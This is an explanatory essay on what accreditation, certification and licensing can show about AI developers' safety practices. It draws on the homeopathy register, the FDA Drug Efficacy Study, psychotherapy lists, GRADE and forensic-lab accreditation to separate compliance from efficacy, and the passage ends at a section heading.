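# Accreditation and licensing of AI developers' safety practices when the evidence for them is uneven

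## What do accreditation, certification and licensing each vouch for?

Accreditation, certification and licensing help people decide whom or what to trust when they cannot check for themselves. A patient cannot test a surgeon before an operation, so an examiner does it and publishes the result. Some governments and companies now want similar arrangements for developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's safety practices, meaning anything it does to reduce or measure the risk from its systems, such as safety training, testing or monitoring. The field is young, and many of these practices are based on little more than custom. An assessor can therefore truthfully state that a firm carried out a practice correctly even though nobody has shown that the practice works.

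In September 2014 the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's regulators of health and care professionals, accredited the Society of Homeopaths' register of practitioners and told patients that they could have confidence in the register. Rickman (2014) reported that the science writer Simon Singh granted that people on such a list would at least have insurance and some code of ethics, but thought the accreditation gave quackery a credibility it had not earned. A spokesperson for the Authority replied that accreditation did not endorse the efficacy of any treatment. According to NHS 111 Wales, the Welsh health service's advice site, there is no good-quality evidence that homeopathy is an effective treatment for any health condition. Singh's objection and the Authority's reply are compatible, because the Authority had vouched only for how the Society ran its register.

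The public probably did not understand it that way. In a later statement, the Professional Standards Authority (2017) repeated that it does not comment on the efficacy of what practitioners on accredited registers do, but it also recommended that people choose only practitioners who are on such a register or under statutory regulation. Practitioners on these registers must also display the Authority's logo. An opinion piece, The Skeptic's *The Society of Homeopaths, and the issues with regulating healthcare*, argued that people could easily go from "this therapist is accredited" to "this therapy is effective".

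Even when the Authority suspended the Society's accreditation, it did not do so on grounds of efficacy. The Professional Standards Authority's *The Authority suspends accreditation of the Society of Homeopaths* (2021) reports that in February 2020 the Authority told the Society to make clear that its members must not practise CEASE (a therapy that its promoters aim at autism) or give advice on vaccination. The Authority added three more conditions after concerns about the appointment of a key official, and in December 2020 a panel found that the Society had not met the conditions then due. To get the suspension lifted, the Society had to show that it put public protection ahead of professional interests in its governance and its handling of complaints. In principle, it could have done so while still registering people to give remedies that have no effect.

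### The terms

People use the words "accreditation", "certification" and "licensing" loosely. *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a report by the consultancy PUBLIC for the British communications regulator Ofcom, reviews eleven schemes and uses "accreditation" for both a check that a product meets a set of criteria and a check that the checkers are competent. It helps to distinguish between these two checks.

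Licensing is legal permission without which nobody may carry on an activity, and which the licensor can withdraw. Certification is a third party's statement that a person, organisation, product or process meets a stated standard, and people without a certificate may carry on regardless. The economist Milton Friedman drew this line with two American examples. In most states of his day, wrote Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, anybody could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed a test could call themselves certified public accountants. In some states only people who had passed an examination could use the title "architect", though anyone could still advise for a fee on how to build a house. (His case against licensing as such belongs with the question of whether AI developers need a licence.)

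Registration is entry on an official list. The law may require it, but it need not involve any test of quality, and in Friedman's version officials must register anyone willing to give a name. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number* (2014), a medical device manufacturer that presents its registration number as a sign of official approval commits misbranding.

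An audit is an independent examination of whether an organisation's claims or conduct meet stated criteria. The usual technical vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It adds that the criteria must be set before the audit starts, and that independence depends on who controls the auditor. If a firm hires an outside consultant and directs the work, the firm is still considered to be examining itself.

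Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher-level body that an assessor, laboratory or training programme is competent to do a stated kind of work. The ISO/IEC definition also requires impartiality and consistent operation, and it limits the recognition to specific activities, so a laboratory's accreditation for blood tests does not cover DNA tests.

### The chain of trust

Accreditation and certification form a chain in which an accreditor assesses a certifier, the certifier audits a firm, and the customer sees the firm's certificate. Each link has its own international standard. In Britain the accreditor is UKAS, the national accreditation service. It has been developing accreditation for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and routines a company uses to run its AI work.

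| Standard | Who has to meet it | What that body does |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assesses and accredits the bodies in the rows below |
| ISO/IEC 17021 | Certifiers of management systems | Audits how an organisation runs itself |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | Examines individuals' knowledge and skill |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Tests samples and calibrates instruments |
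| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Checks a product, process or service against a specification |

The chain of bodies vouching for other bodies has to end somewhere. An accreditor's authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance, and accreditors largely check one another through peer assessment.

Accreditation and certification can provide evidence that something works only if the underlying standard requires it. ISO/IEC define conformity assessment as a demonstration that "specified requirements" are fulfilled, and a specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated. A standard could require that a remedy go through thirty dilutions or that it lower blood pressure by ten points. The same accreditor and certifier could check either requirement with equal rigour, and the certificates would look much alike. If the standard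 doesn't require evidence that the remedy works, adding more layers of accreditation won't correct the omission.

### Persons, organisations, methods, products and claims

Schemes also differ in what they examine. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to raise the quality of firms that check AI systems for others: certifying the individuals who do the checking, certifying the processes they use (such as a bias audit), and accrediting the firms. It leaves certification of AI products out of scope.

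The government decided to start with the individuals. It objected to certifying processes partly because of cost and delay, and partly because best practice is still emerging, so a certificate "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". A related problem with accrediting firms was the shortage of standards to accredit them against. The consortium that is to build the new profession launched in June 2026. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the consortium's first-year tasks are a code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need from clients, all ahead of any certification scheme.

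This is a sensible order of work, but it only postpones the question about methods. An examination for AI auditors has to cover some auditing methods. If nobody knows which of those methods catch problems, examiners will test whether candidates know the customary ones, and the certificate will show only that its holder knows them.

Trust in one thing also tends to spread to another. In the homeopaths' case, it spread from an organisation to its members and then to their method. A certificate for a company's management system can similarly encourage trust in the company's products. Products can also be assessed directly. PUBLIC's report describes Ofcom's power under the Online Safety Act to require online services to use "accredited" technology, meaning technology that meets minimum standards of accuracy in detecting terrorist or child-abuse material. In the terms above, this is certification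 of a product, and it concerns whether the product works. The Authority uses "accreditation" for a very different assurance.

A scheme can vouch for as little as a single claim. That may be the most useful unit for AI developers, because a developer makes many claims of very different strength about the same system.

### Competence and validity, compliance and efficacy

Competence is the ability to carry out a procedure as laid down. Validity is a property of the procedure itself. A valid test gives the right answer at a known rate, and a valid treatment has the effect people use it for. An assessor can check competence by watching someone work, setting an examination or reading records. Checking validity requires studies in which the right answer is known independently. Watching skilled people work is no substitute, because two well-trained examiners can follow the same protocol and agree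 every time, yet be wrong every time. The best-known examples of this problem come from forensic laboratories.

An organisation's claims about itself can be divided in a similar way. A compliance claim is that the organisation followed a stated rule or plan. An efficacy claim is that a practice reduces or measures a risk as it is said to. Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. "We ran the tests before release" is a compliance claim, which an auditor with access to the logs can settle in an afternoon. "The tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it" is an efficacy claim. The logs aren't enough to settle it, because the auditor would need to know how often such tests miss an ability that is there, which means trying them on models already known to have it.

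The ISO/IEC terms "verification" and "validation" come close to this distinction. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The fit is loose because some evidence of efficacy is also a past result. For example, an auditor can verify that a filter blocked 95% of the attacks in a particular trial. Whether it will block next year's attacks is a matter for validation, which gives weaker assurance because it confirms only that the claim is plausible.

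A scheme can move from one kind of claim towards the other. After a public consultation in 2020, the Professional Standards Authority added a public interest test to its requirements. Its *Supplementary guidance* (2021) explains how the test works. The organisation that keeps the register states what benefits it claims for its members' work and must show that each claim is more likely true than not. The Authority sorts the evidence into stronger (systematic reviews, peer-reviewed research), moderate and weaker (anecdotes, unverified surveys of members). It then gives a red, amber or green rating for benefit, risk of harm, and honesty in advertising. Any red or amber sends the decision to a panel, which has to weigh benefits and risks together, so a red for benefit does not mean automatic refusal. The version now in force, the Authority's *Standards for Accredited Registers* (2026), expects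 "objective evidence that service users benefit from the practice". The Society of Homeopaths left the programme on 23 July 2021, six days before the date on the guidance, so the Authority apparently never had to rate homeopathy under the new test.

For these ratings, the Authority relies on bodies such as Cochrane, which reviews medical trials, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments. It does no research of its own. An accreditor can grade efficacy with little work when others have already run and reviewed the studies.

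### What a pass is worth

Even when an assessor judges most practices correctly, a practice that passes may be only slightly more likely to work than not. Suppose 30 of 100 practices work. An assessor who passes 90% of those, and mistakenly passes 30% of the other 70, will pass 27 practices that work and 21 that don't. A pass therefore raises the probability that a practice works from 30% to 56%.

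In general, if a share $b$ of practices work, and the assessor passes a share $s$ of those that work and a share $f$ of those that do not, then the share of passed practices that work is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Lowering $f$, the rate of wrongful passes, does the most to raise the figure. If the assessor in the example recognised every practice that works ($s$ = 100%), the figure would rise only from 56% to 59%. Cutting wrongful passes from 30% to 5% instead would raise it to about 89%. The table holds $s$ at 90% and varies the other two.

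| Wrongful passes | If 10 in 100 practices work | If 30 in 100 work | If 60 in 100 work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 30% | 25% | 56% | 82% |
| 5% | 67% | 89% | 96% |

The top row is roughly the position of an assessor who checks compliance and nothing else. Firms can carry out a useless practice as faithfully as a useful one, so both pass at the same rate, and a pass leaves the reader's estimate where it started. (Perhaps careful firms also choose better practices, in which case the pass carries a little information, but the assessor has not measured how much.)

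Few AI safety practices have been properly tested, so nobody knows which cell of the table applies. The share of practices that work is unknown. The government's roadmap cites an estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm, but this is a rough figure and concerns tools for assessing AI systems, not developers' safety practices. The rate of wrongful passes is even harder to measure, because that requires a set of practices already known not to work, and the research needed to produce that set is missing. An accreditor can confirm that an assessor is trained, impartial and consistent without learning anything about $f$.

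An assessor could respond by refusing to pass anything untested. Suppose researchers have studied only 20 of the 100 practices, 6 of those 20 work, and the assessor judges them with the better error rates. About 6 practices pass, and 89% of them work, so a pass is now good evidence that a practice works. But about 25 of the roughly 94 practices without a pass also work. That is 26%, barely below the 30% at the start, so the lack of a pass is almost no evidence that a practice doesn't work. A regulator who treated it as a failing grade would reject most of the useful practices along with the useless ones.

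So a strict scheme in such a field needs separate marks for "tested and failed" and "not yet tested". The Authority gives both the same mark, since its red rating for benefit covers activities with little or no evidence behind them as well as activities that an authoritative body does not recommend. This matters little for homeopathy, which researchers have tested in many trials. It matters more for practices that nobody has yet tried to test, because an honest assessor could report little about them except that they are untested.

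## How did medicine and psychotherapy sort treatments already in use?

In 1962, thousands of drugs on the US market had not been tested for effectiveness. Since 1938, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had required companies to show only that a new drug was safe. That year, Congress began requiring them to show that their drugs also worked, both new drugs and those already approved. The resulting review, the Drug Efficacy Study, was one of the largest attempts to grade a profession's existing practices. Psychologists tried something similar with talking therapies in the 1990s and ran into some of the same problems.

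### What counted as evidence before 1962

For half a century, doctors had relied on a voluntary certificate. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, an official history by Junod, describes how the American Medical Association set up a council in 1905 to check drugs for a fee. Only drugs with the council's seal could be advertised in the association's journal. The council wanted clinical studies but had no money to pay for them and no authority to demand them, so it went largely by the opinions of respected specialists. The association ended the scheme in 1955.

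The evidence that companies sent to the FDA was often worse. The agency's former chief counsel recalled that a company doctor would hand out samples of a new drug, and a physician would write back that eight patients had tried it and all "got along fine".

An earlier case shows how little such letters prove. In the 1930s the FDA seized Banbar, a mixture of milk sugar and horsetail that some diabetics were taking instead of insulin. The maker defended himself with letters from grateful customers. Officials matched a selection of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes. The maker still won, because the law at the time required proof that he intended to defraud. An auditor could have confirmed that every letter was genuine without learning whether Banbar worked.

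### The standard and the grades

The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Junod reports that lawyers have read this as a fairly low bar, because Congress could have written the stricter "preponderance of evidence" and did not. But the law was demanding about the type of evidence, which had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations by qualified experts. Testimony to Congress made clear that this meant, at a minimum, control groups, random allocation of patients and standard criteria for judging the result, and few companies had ever run studies of this type.

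In 1966 the FDA hired the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to do the first review. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study*, 180 specialists sat on 30 panels and drew on four sources: a brief from the drug's sponsor, further evidence they requested from the sponsor, the FDA's files, and medical literature the panellists found themselves. The panels judged each claim for a drug separately, so a drug promoted for five conditions received five verdicts.

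The panels used six grades. Four of them formed a scale, and a drug's place on it determined how long the FDA gave the manufacturer to produce better evidence. The periods below come from *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

| Panel's grade | Time the manufacturer had to produce more evidence |
|---|---|
| Effective | None needed |
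| Probably effective | 12 months |
| Possibly effective | 6 months |
| Ineffective | 30 days |

The drug could stay on sale during these periods, which made the middle grades a kind of conditional approval.

The other two grades were "effective, but", to which the panels attached a reservation, and "ineffective as a fixed combination". In 1971 the Academy had to hold a meeting to clarify what "effective, but" meant, and specialists re-evaluated the drugs in that grade field by field. The grade for combinations applied where there was no substantial reason to believe that each ingredient added to the effect. A pill could therefore fail even if patients who took it got better, because one ingredient could have produced the whole effect. Psychologists had no equivalent of this grade when they listed therapies, which led to the best-known objection to their lists.

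When the FDA announced its own conclusions, it seems to have replaced the panels' word "ineffective" with "lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness". The court noticed the change but did not treat it as significant. The FDA's wording was more accurate because it covered both drugs that had failed good trials and drugs that had never been through one, but it did not distinguish between them.

### What the panels found

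The Council delivered 2,824 reports between October 1967 and April 1969, covering about 3,700 drugs from 237 companies. For the same work, FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* puts the total at about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. The panels found 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed and rated 40% of the individual uses as less than "effective".

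Those two figures are consistent because the average product had between four and five approved uses. If 60% of uses pass, and the passing uses are spread at random across products, the chance that all of a typical product's uses pass is about 9% ($0.6^{4.7} \approx 0.09$). This calculation is rough, since some products had one use and others had many. But it suggests that the typical drug of the period worked for only some of the conditions its maker promoted it for, and a single grade for each drug would have concealed most of this variation.

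The panels' verdicts were also softer than the law's language suggests. *Cardiovascular Drugs* (Freis, 1970) reports on behalf of the two panels that reviewed some 300 heart and circulation products. In several categories the panels found no well-designed controlled trials, and the evidence was often a few testimonials. But the documentation was good or excellent for digitalis, diuretics and many drugs for high blood pressure.

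The long-acting nitrates, which doctors prescribed to prevent the chest pain of angina, show why testimonials were so misleading. Angina varies from week to week and responds to reassurance. In one careful trial that Freis describes, half of the patients on placebo reported fewer attacks over the first two to four months, and none of the long-acting oral drugs did better than the placebo. A doctor who had tried one of these drugs on eight patients could honestly have reported that about four improved. The panels could not rely on laboratory measurements either. One drug reduced exercise-induced changes in the electrocardiogram, but Freis held that this did not guarantee that it would prevent attacks over months of treatment.

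The panels still had to give a grade. Where they lacked a conclusive trial, Freis writes, they relied on published reports and their members' clinical experience. The American Medical Association's council had used much the same method. Some drugs may therefore have been rated "effective" on the opinion of six specialists, so the 60% of uses that passed is best read as an upper bound on the share backed by good trials.

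Freis criticized drug combinations most harshly. Manufacturers sold extracts of the plant *Rauwolfia*, which lowers blood pressure, mixed with phenobarbital, bioflavonoids and even vitamins, and he attributed some of these products to "wishful thinking, blind faith, and ignorance". He did accept pills that combined suitable doses of a diuretic and reserpine (the active compound in *Rauwolfia*), because both ingredients worked and a single tablet was convenient.

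### How long removal took

The FDA then had to take the failed drugs off the market. Courts blocked its first attempts, which targeted the bioflavonoid drugs and a combination product called Panalba. The law entitled manufacturers to a hearing before withdrawal, and hearings for thousands of products would have taken decades.

The FDA wrote rules about what evidence a company needed to get a hearing. Junod explains that the company had to submit positive results from at least two well-controlled clinical studies. The studies could compare the drug with a placebo, another drug or even past patients, but uncontrolled studies did not count. By the end of 1971 the FDA had disposed of dozens of requests for hearings without granting one.

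Manufacturers objected that the FDA was changing its standards for drugs it had already approved. In *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association v. Finch* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware said that the rules of September 1969 applied new standards retroactively and put at risk thousands of products that the FDA had approved and had not yet challenged. In a separate case, one company complained that nobody had warned it that long clinical experience would count for so little. The complaint had some merit, since the companies had met the standard of their day and few studies from before 1962 could have met the new one. But unfairness to manufacturers gives patients no reason to think that the drugs worked, and the courts eventually upheld the FDA's approach.

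Public health campaigners, by contrast, thought the FDA was moving too slowly. The American Public Health Association sued, and in August 1972 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia agreed. The agency had told the court that it would publish all its findings by July 1971, but in February 1972 it admitted that it had not evaluated 814 of the reports. It had also decided not to rate 260 reports on over-the-counter medicines, even though the Council's work indicated that only a quarter of such medicines were effective. The judge held that the grace periods had no basis in the statute. Congress had already allowed manufacturers two years to prepare, and by 1972 they had had at least four more years' notice of the requirement.

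By 1984, 22 years after the law, the FDA had completed 98% of the programme. It had reduced the grades to "effective" and "ineffective", and had rated about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 ineffective. One tally of final actions up to that year lists 2,225 products as effective, 1,051 as not effective and 167 as pending.

The last few per cent took far longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists final decisions from July 2020 on pentaerythritol tetranitrate, one of the long-acting nitrates, and on isoxsuprine, a drug for widening blood vessels in the limbs. Freis had singled out both classes for poor evidence half a century earlier. The agency still lists six cases as open, including one on extended-release nitroglycerin. Products can stay on the market while their case is open, so a manufacturer with a weak drug gains from every year of delay.

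I think the study nonetheless did more than remove a thousand or so products.

FDA reviewers published hundreds of critiques of old studies, and Junod says this work taught them how to judge a trial. Robert Temple, who joined the agency in 1972, remembered most of the old studies as "inadequate beyond belief", often with no protocol and almost never with a statistical plan. New applications soon improved because companies knew what would fail.

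### GRADE

The Drug Efficacy Study used one scale for two judgements. A rating of "possibly effective" described the evidence for a product and also determined how long it could stay on sale. Most medical guideline groups now make these judgements separately, using a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which Guyatt, Oxman, Vist and colleagues (2008) set out in *GRADE*.

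Raters begin with one outcome, such as deaths within a year, and collect all the studies that measured it. They then give this evidence a starting level of high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers only record what happened to people who did or did not get the treatment, start at low. The raters then move the rating down or up.

| Reason | Direction | What the raters look for |
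|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Down | Flaws such as poor blinding or many patients dropping out |
| Inconsistency | Down | Studies that disagree without an explanation |
| Indirectness | Down | Patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from the ones in question |
| Imprecision | Down | So few patients that the true effect could be large or negligible |
| Publication bias | Down | Signs that unfavourable studies never appeared in print |
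| Large effect | Up | A difference too big for bias to explain easily |
| Dose-response | Up | More treatment goes with more effect |
| Opposing bias | Up | The likely biases would have hidden the effect, yet it appeared |

Suppose that six small randomised trials show that a drug reduces angina attacks. Their evidence starts with a rating of high. If patients could tell which pill they were taking, the raters move it down a level for risk of bias. If the combined result is compatible with both a useful benefit and none, they move it down another level for imprecision, to low. If the trials had measured only electrocardiogram changes, and not the pain that patients care about, the evidence would drop a further level for indirectness. Raters can also move evidence up. Nobody needed a randomised trial to be sure that insulin saves people in a diabetic coma, because almost all of them died without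 it.

A guideline panel makes its recommendation in a separate step. It weighs the certainty of the evidence together with the size of the benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost, then labels the recommendation strong or weak. High-certainty evidence can still lead to a weak recommendation. For example, trials might show with high certainty that a drug prevents blood clots but causes bleeding, and sensible patients will then make different choices about taking it. A panel can also make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, though GRADE's developers discourage this outside special cases, such as a cheap and fairly safe treatment for a condition that is likely to kill if untreated.

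Unlike the FDA's final categories, GRADE also separates treatments that were tested and failed from those not yet tested. A treatment that large trials have shown to be useless gets a rating of high certainty that it has no worthwhile effect, while one that nobody has studied properly gets a rating of very low certainty. These ratings require a good deal of judgement. Two raters can disagree about whether a flaw should lower the rating by one level or not at all, and GRADE makes their reasons visible but does not ensure that they agree.

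### Lists of therapies that work

Psychotherapy had no regulator that could take a treatment off the market. In the 1990s a division of the American Psychological Association began publishing lists of therapies with good evidence, partly so that training programmes and insurers would know which to favour. *Defining Empirically Supported Therapies* (Chambless and Hollon, 1998) gave the criteria that became standard.

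To count as "efficacious", a therapy had to beat no treatment, a placebo or another treatment in controlled studies, or match a treatment with established efficacy in a study large enough to detect a moderate difference. At least two independent research teams had to show this. The studies needed a treatment manual or its equivalent, a clearly defined group of patients, reliable measures of outcome and a sound analysis. A therapy with only one such study, or with support from only one team, was "possibly efficacious". A therapy was "efficacious and specific" if it beat a placebo or a genuine rival treatment in at least two independent settings.

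The requirement for independent teams was a strength, since the inventors of a therapy tend to get better results with it than other people do. But under any rule that counts successes, an ineffective therapy can pass if researchers run enough trials. Suppose a therapy does nothing, and each trial has a 2.5% chance of favouring it by luck. If researchers run two trials, the chance that both favour it is under 0.1%. If they run 20, the chance that at least two do is about 9%. If flexible analysis raises the risk of a false success to 10% per trial, the chance with 20 trials is about 61%. When results conflicted, Chambless and Hollon required the preponderance of well-controlled data to support the therapy, but that doesn't help if the failed trials are never published.

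Comparison with no treatment is also an easy test for a therapy to pass, because patients in therapy get attention and hope, while patients on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. The angina trial gives an idea of how much this difference might matter.

*Empirically Supported Treatment* (Tolin, McKay, Forman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a replacement for the 1998 criteria. Reviewers would start from systematic reviews of all the trials and rate the evidence as GRADE does. They would also consider whether the improvement was large enough for patients to notice, and whether it extended to work and relationships as well as symptoms. For a "very strong" recommendation, a therapy would need high-quality evidence of meaningful improvement in both symptoms and daily functioning, lasting at least three months after treatment ended, plus at least one good study outside a research clinic.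 Under the 1998 criteria, a therapy could qualify with two statistically significant results without meeting any of these requirements.

In *Evaluating the Evidential Value of Empirically Supported Psychological Treatments (ESTs)*, Sakaluk, Williams, Kilshaw and colleagues (2019) tested the evidence behind the older listings. They re-examined the trials cited for therapies on the psychologists' online list. They looked for misreported statistics and estimated the trials' power (the chance of detecting a real effect). They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, and a measure called the R-index.

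The R-index detects sets of trials that report more successes than their statistical power predicts. If ten trials each have 60% power, meaning a 60% chance of success, about six should succeed. If all ten do, the success rate exceeds the power by 40 percentage points, and the R-index subtracts this excess from the power to give 20%. A low score suggests that failed trials went unpublished or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they got a positive result.

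Power and replicability were low for almost all the therapies, and those the list rated as having "strong" support did not consistently outperform those with "modest" support. Power improved in later trials, but the strength of the evidence for efficacy did not. These results do not show that the therapies fail, since a good therapy can also be tested in small trials. But the difference between the list's two main grades was much less informative for patients than it appeared.

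### The purple hat

Even a perfect trial comparing a therapy with no treatment can't show which part of the therapy works. *Psychology Should List Empirically Supported Principles of Change (ESPs) and Not Credential Trademarked Therapies or Other Treatment Packages* (Rosen and Davison, 2003) gives the hypothetical example of a therapist who treats phobias by having patients face what they fear while wearing a purple hat. Facing the feared thing, which psychologists call exposure, is known to help, so two good trials would show that purple hat therapy works better than no treatment. The therapy would then qualify for the list, and its inventor could sell training courses in it, even though the hat adds nothing.

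The top grade of the 1998 criteria doesn't solve this, because purple hat therapy includes exposure and so would also beat a placebo. The only way to find out whether the hat helps is to compare exposure with it and exposure without it. The drug panels asked the same question about *Rauwolfia* with vitamins, and they had a grade for products that failed this test.

Rosen and Davison were thinking of a real therapy, eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), in which patients recall a traumatic event while following the therapist's moving finger with their eyes. Trials have found that it helps people with post-traumatic stress, but critics attribute the benefit to the recalling, which resembles exposure therapy. In *Eye Movement Desensitization and Reprocessing (EMDR)*, Davidson and Parker (2001) pooled the trials and found no significant extra benefit from the eye movements. Lee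 and Cuijpers (2013) found a moderate one in *A Meta-Analysis of the Contribution of Eye Movements in Processing Emotional Memories*. The eye movements may therefore not be a purple hat, but EMDR got onto lists well before there was good evidence that they help.

Rosen and Davison proposed listing principles of change, such as exposure, instead of branded packages. A therapist who knew the principle could apply it without buying the package, and a new package would get no credit for old ingredients. This seems like the right goal, but testing ingredients separately can require much larger trials. A trial needs about 26 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), and an effect that large is plausible when a treatment is compared with a waiting list. It needs nearly 400 per group to detect a small effect of 0.2, which may be all that one ingredient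 adds. Principles are also vaguer than manuals, so two therapists who both claim to use exposure may do quite different things. A list could reasonably keep the packages and note which ingredients researchers have tested separately.

### Accrediting the training instead

Another approach is to accredit the programmes that train therapists instead of the treatments. The American Psychological Association accredits doctoral programmes in clinical psychology against standards for curriculum, supervised practice and the competencies students must acquire. Baker, McFall and Shoham (2008), in *Current Status and Future Prospects of Clinical Psychology*, argued that the association was accrediting programmes whose graduates had little grounding in science and often did not use the best-supported treatments. They backed a rival, the Psychological Clinical Science Accreditation System, which began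 in 2007. It accepts only research-oriented PhD programmes and puts more weight on what graduates go on to do.

One advantage of accrediting training over keeping a list of treatments is that a well-trained therapist can change methods when the evidence changes. But the people who write the curriculum then have to decide what works. Supporters of the newer system mostly compare graduates' examination results and careers. Research-oriented programmes do better on these measures, as one would expect, because they admit few applicants and choose those with strong academic records. To show that accreditation itself helps patients, researchers would have to compare how patients fare with therapists from each kind of programme, and adjust for differences in who is admitted.

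### The homeopaths again

The Society of Homeopaths left the Professional Standards Authority's programme before the Authority could apply its public interest test to homeopathy, but the test can still be compared with the American drug law.

As written, the Authority's threshold of "more likely than not" is higher than the one Congress set in 1962, since it is roughly the "preponderance" standard that Congress left out of the drug law. But the Authority gives some weight even to weak evidence, and would have given a little to reports from grateful patients, while the FDA refused to consider such reports or any uncontrolled study. For a treatment like homeopathy, whose users often report feeling better, the rule about which evidence counts probably matters more than the threshold.

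The consequences of failure differ too. A drug that lost its approval could no longer be sold legally, whereas a homeopath whose register loses accreditation loses the use of a logo but can keep treating patients.

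## Does accrediting a laboratory show that its methods work?

Most American crime laboratories gained accreditation before anyone had properly measured how often their examiners made mistakes. According to the National Research Council's *Strengthening Oversight of Forensic Science Practice*, about 81% of publicly funded crime laboratories in a 2005 census were accredited. The first well-designed study of fingerprint examiners' errors appeared in 2011, and the first of firearms examiners' errors in 2014. Accreditors could not have checked those error rates earlier, so forensic science is a good test of how much accreditation shows about whether a method works.

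### What the assessors examine

The usual standard is ISO/IEC 17025, which covers all testing laboratories, including those that test drinking water and those that compare bullets. The main American forensic accreditor, an offshoot of the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors, began accrediting laboratories to it in 2004. According to the National Research Council, this accreditor required calibration, complete records, training, regular proficiency tests and safeguards against losing or contaminating evidence. It also required someone to review a portion of each examiner's work and monitor testimony in court.

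A further requirement, that technical procedures be validated, bears directly on whether the methods work. Under the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must validate any method it has devised or modified. For an established standard method, it only has to verify that it can perform the method properly. Validation should be as extensive as the application needs, but ISO/IEC 17025 sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum error rate.

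A laboratory can validate its method for measuring alcohol in blood by buying samples of known concentration and seeing how close its results come. To compare bullets, an examiner looks at two of them under a microscope and judges whether the scratches are similar enough to have come from one gun. Validating that judgement requires giving many examiners hundreds of pairs of known origin and counting the mistakes. But an assessor who finds a written procedure, good training records and a few successful trials may be satisfied without learning how often the method gives the wrong answer.

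Accreditation is more useful against bad management. When the Houston police laboratory came under scrutiny in 2002, investigators found poor documentation, inadequately trained staff, no quality assurance programme and falsified results ("drylabbing"). Outside assessors should notice most of these problems, although the Council warns that accreditation cannot stop people who deliberately break the rules.

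### Why the 2009 report asked for accreditation and research

DNA testing let investigators check the results of older forensic methods. In 2002 the FBI used it to re-examine 80 cases in which its examiners had judged hairs indistinguishable under the microscope, and in 9 of them the hairs came from different people. By 2016 DNA testing had exonerated 342 defendants in the United States, many of them convicted partly on faulty forensic testimony.

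Congress commissioned the National Research Council to review the whole field of forensic science. The resulting report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), found that courts were admitting bite-mark and firearms evidence without any meaningful validation or measured error rate, and that training, resources and standards varied widely between laboratories.

These problems needed different remedies. The Council called for mandatory accreditation and certification, partly because voluntary schemes left large gaps. Only New York, Oklahoma and Texas required laboratories to be accredited, and about two-thirds of fingerprint analysis took place outside crime laboratories, often in police identification units that did not take part in accreditation. The Council also wanted research on validity, because making every unit follow the same procedure would not show whether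 the procedure worked.

The accreditors were also poorly placed to do that research. Their inspectors had to be employees of accredited laboratories, so an inspector who doubted that firearms comparison worked would have been doubting his own employer's work. The directors of those laboratories elected the delegates' board.

### Two tests of validity

In 2015 President Obama asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, what else would help ensure that forensic evidence is valid. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) set two tests for forensic methods.

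A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have measured its repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy and found them adequate for its intended use. It has validity as applied in a particular case if the examiner has shown that he can use it reliably, did so in that case, and claims no more certainty than the studies support.

Researchers can test each step of an objective method separately, but when a method depends on an examiner's judgement, they have to treat the examiner as a "black box" and count the wrong answers. PCAST wanted such studies to use samples as difficult as those in real cases and to fix the analysis in advance. It also wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run them, and more than one group to reach similar results.

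Experience could not show that the methods worked, because examiners rarely find out when they are wrong. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified to an error rate of one in 11 million. The bureau had made 11 million identifications and knew of one mistake, and he assumed there were no others.

PCAST also wrote that accreditation, certification, proficiency tests and codes of ethics could not replace evidence of validity, and that pseudoscientific disciplines have them too. The Society of Homeopaths, for example, had a code of ethics and, until 2021, an accredited register.

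### What an upper bound means

If examiners compare 100 pairs of bullets from different guns and never wrongly declare a match, their true error rate might still be 1%. At that rate, they would make no mistakes in 100 comparisons more than a third of the time. PCAST therefore wanted juries to hear an upper 95% confidence bound as well as the observed rate.

The bound is the highest error rate that would still produce a result at least this good one time in 20. For $n$ independent comparisons without an error, it is the value of $p$ that solves

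$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

If a method makes no errors in 100 comparisons, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 3%. With 10 comparisons, the bound is 26%, so a method that is wrong a quarter of the time could still have a perfect record. Examiners would need about 3,000 comparisons without an error to get the bound below 0.1%.

### The verdicts

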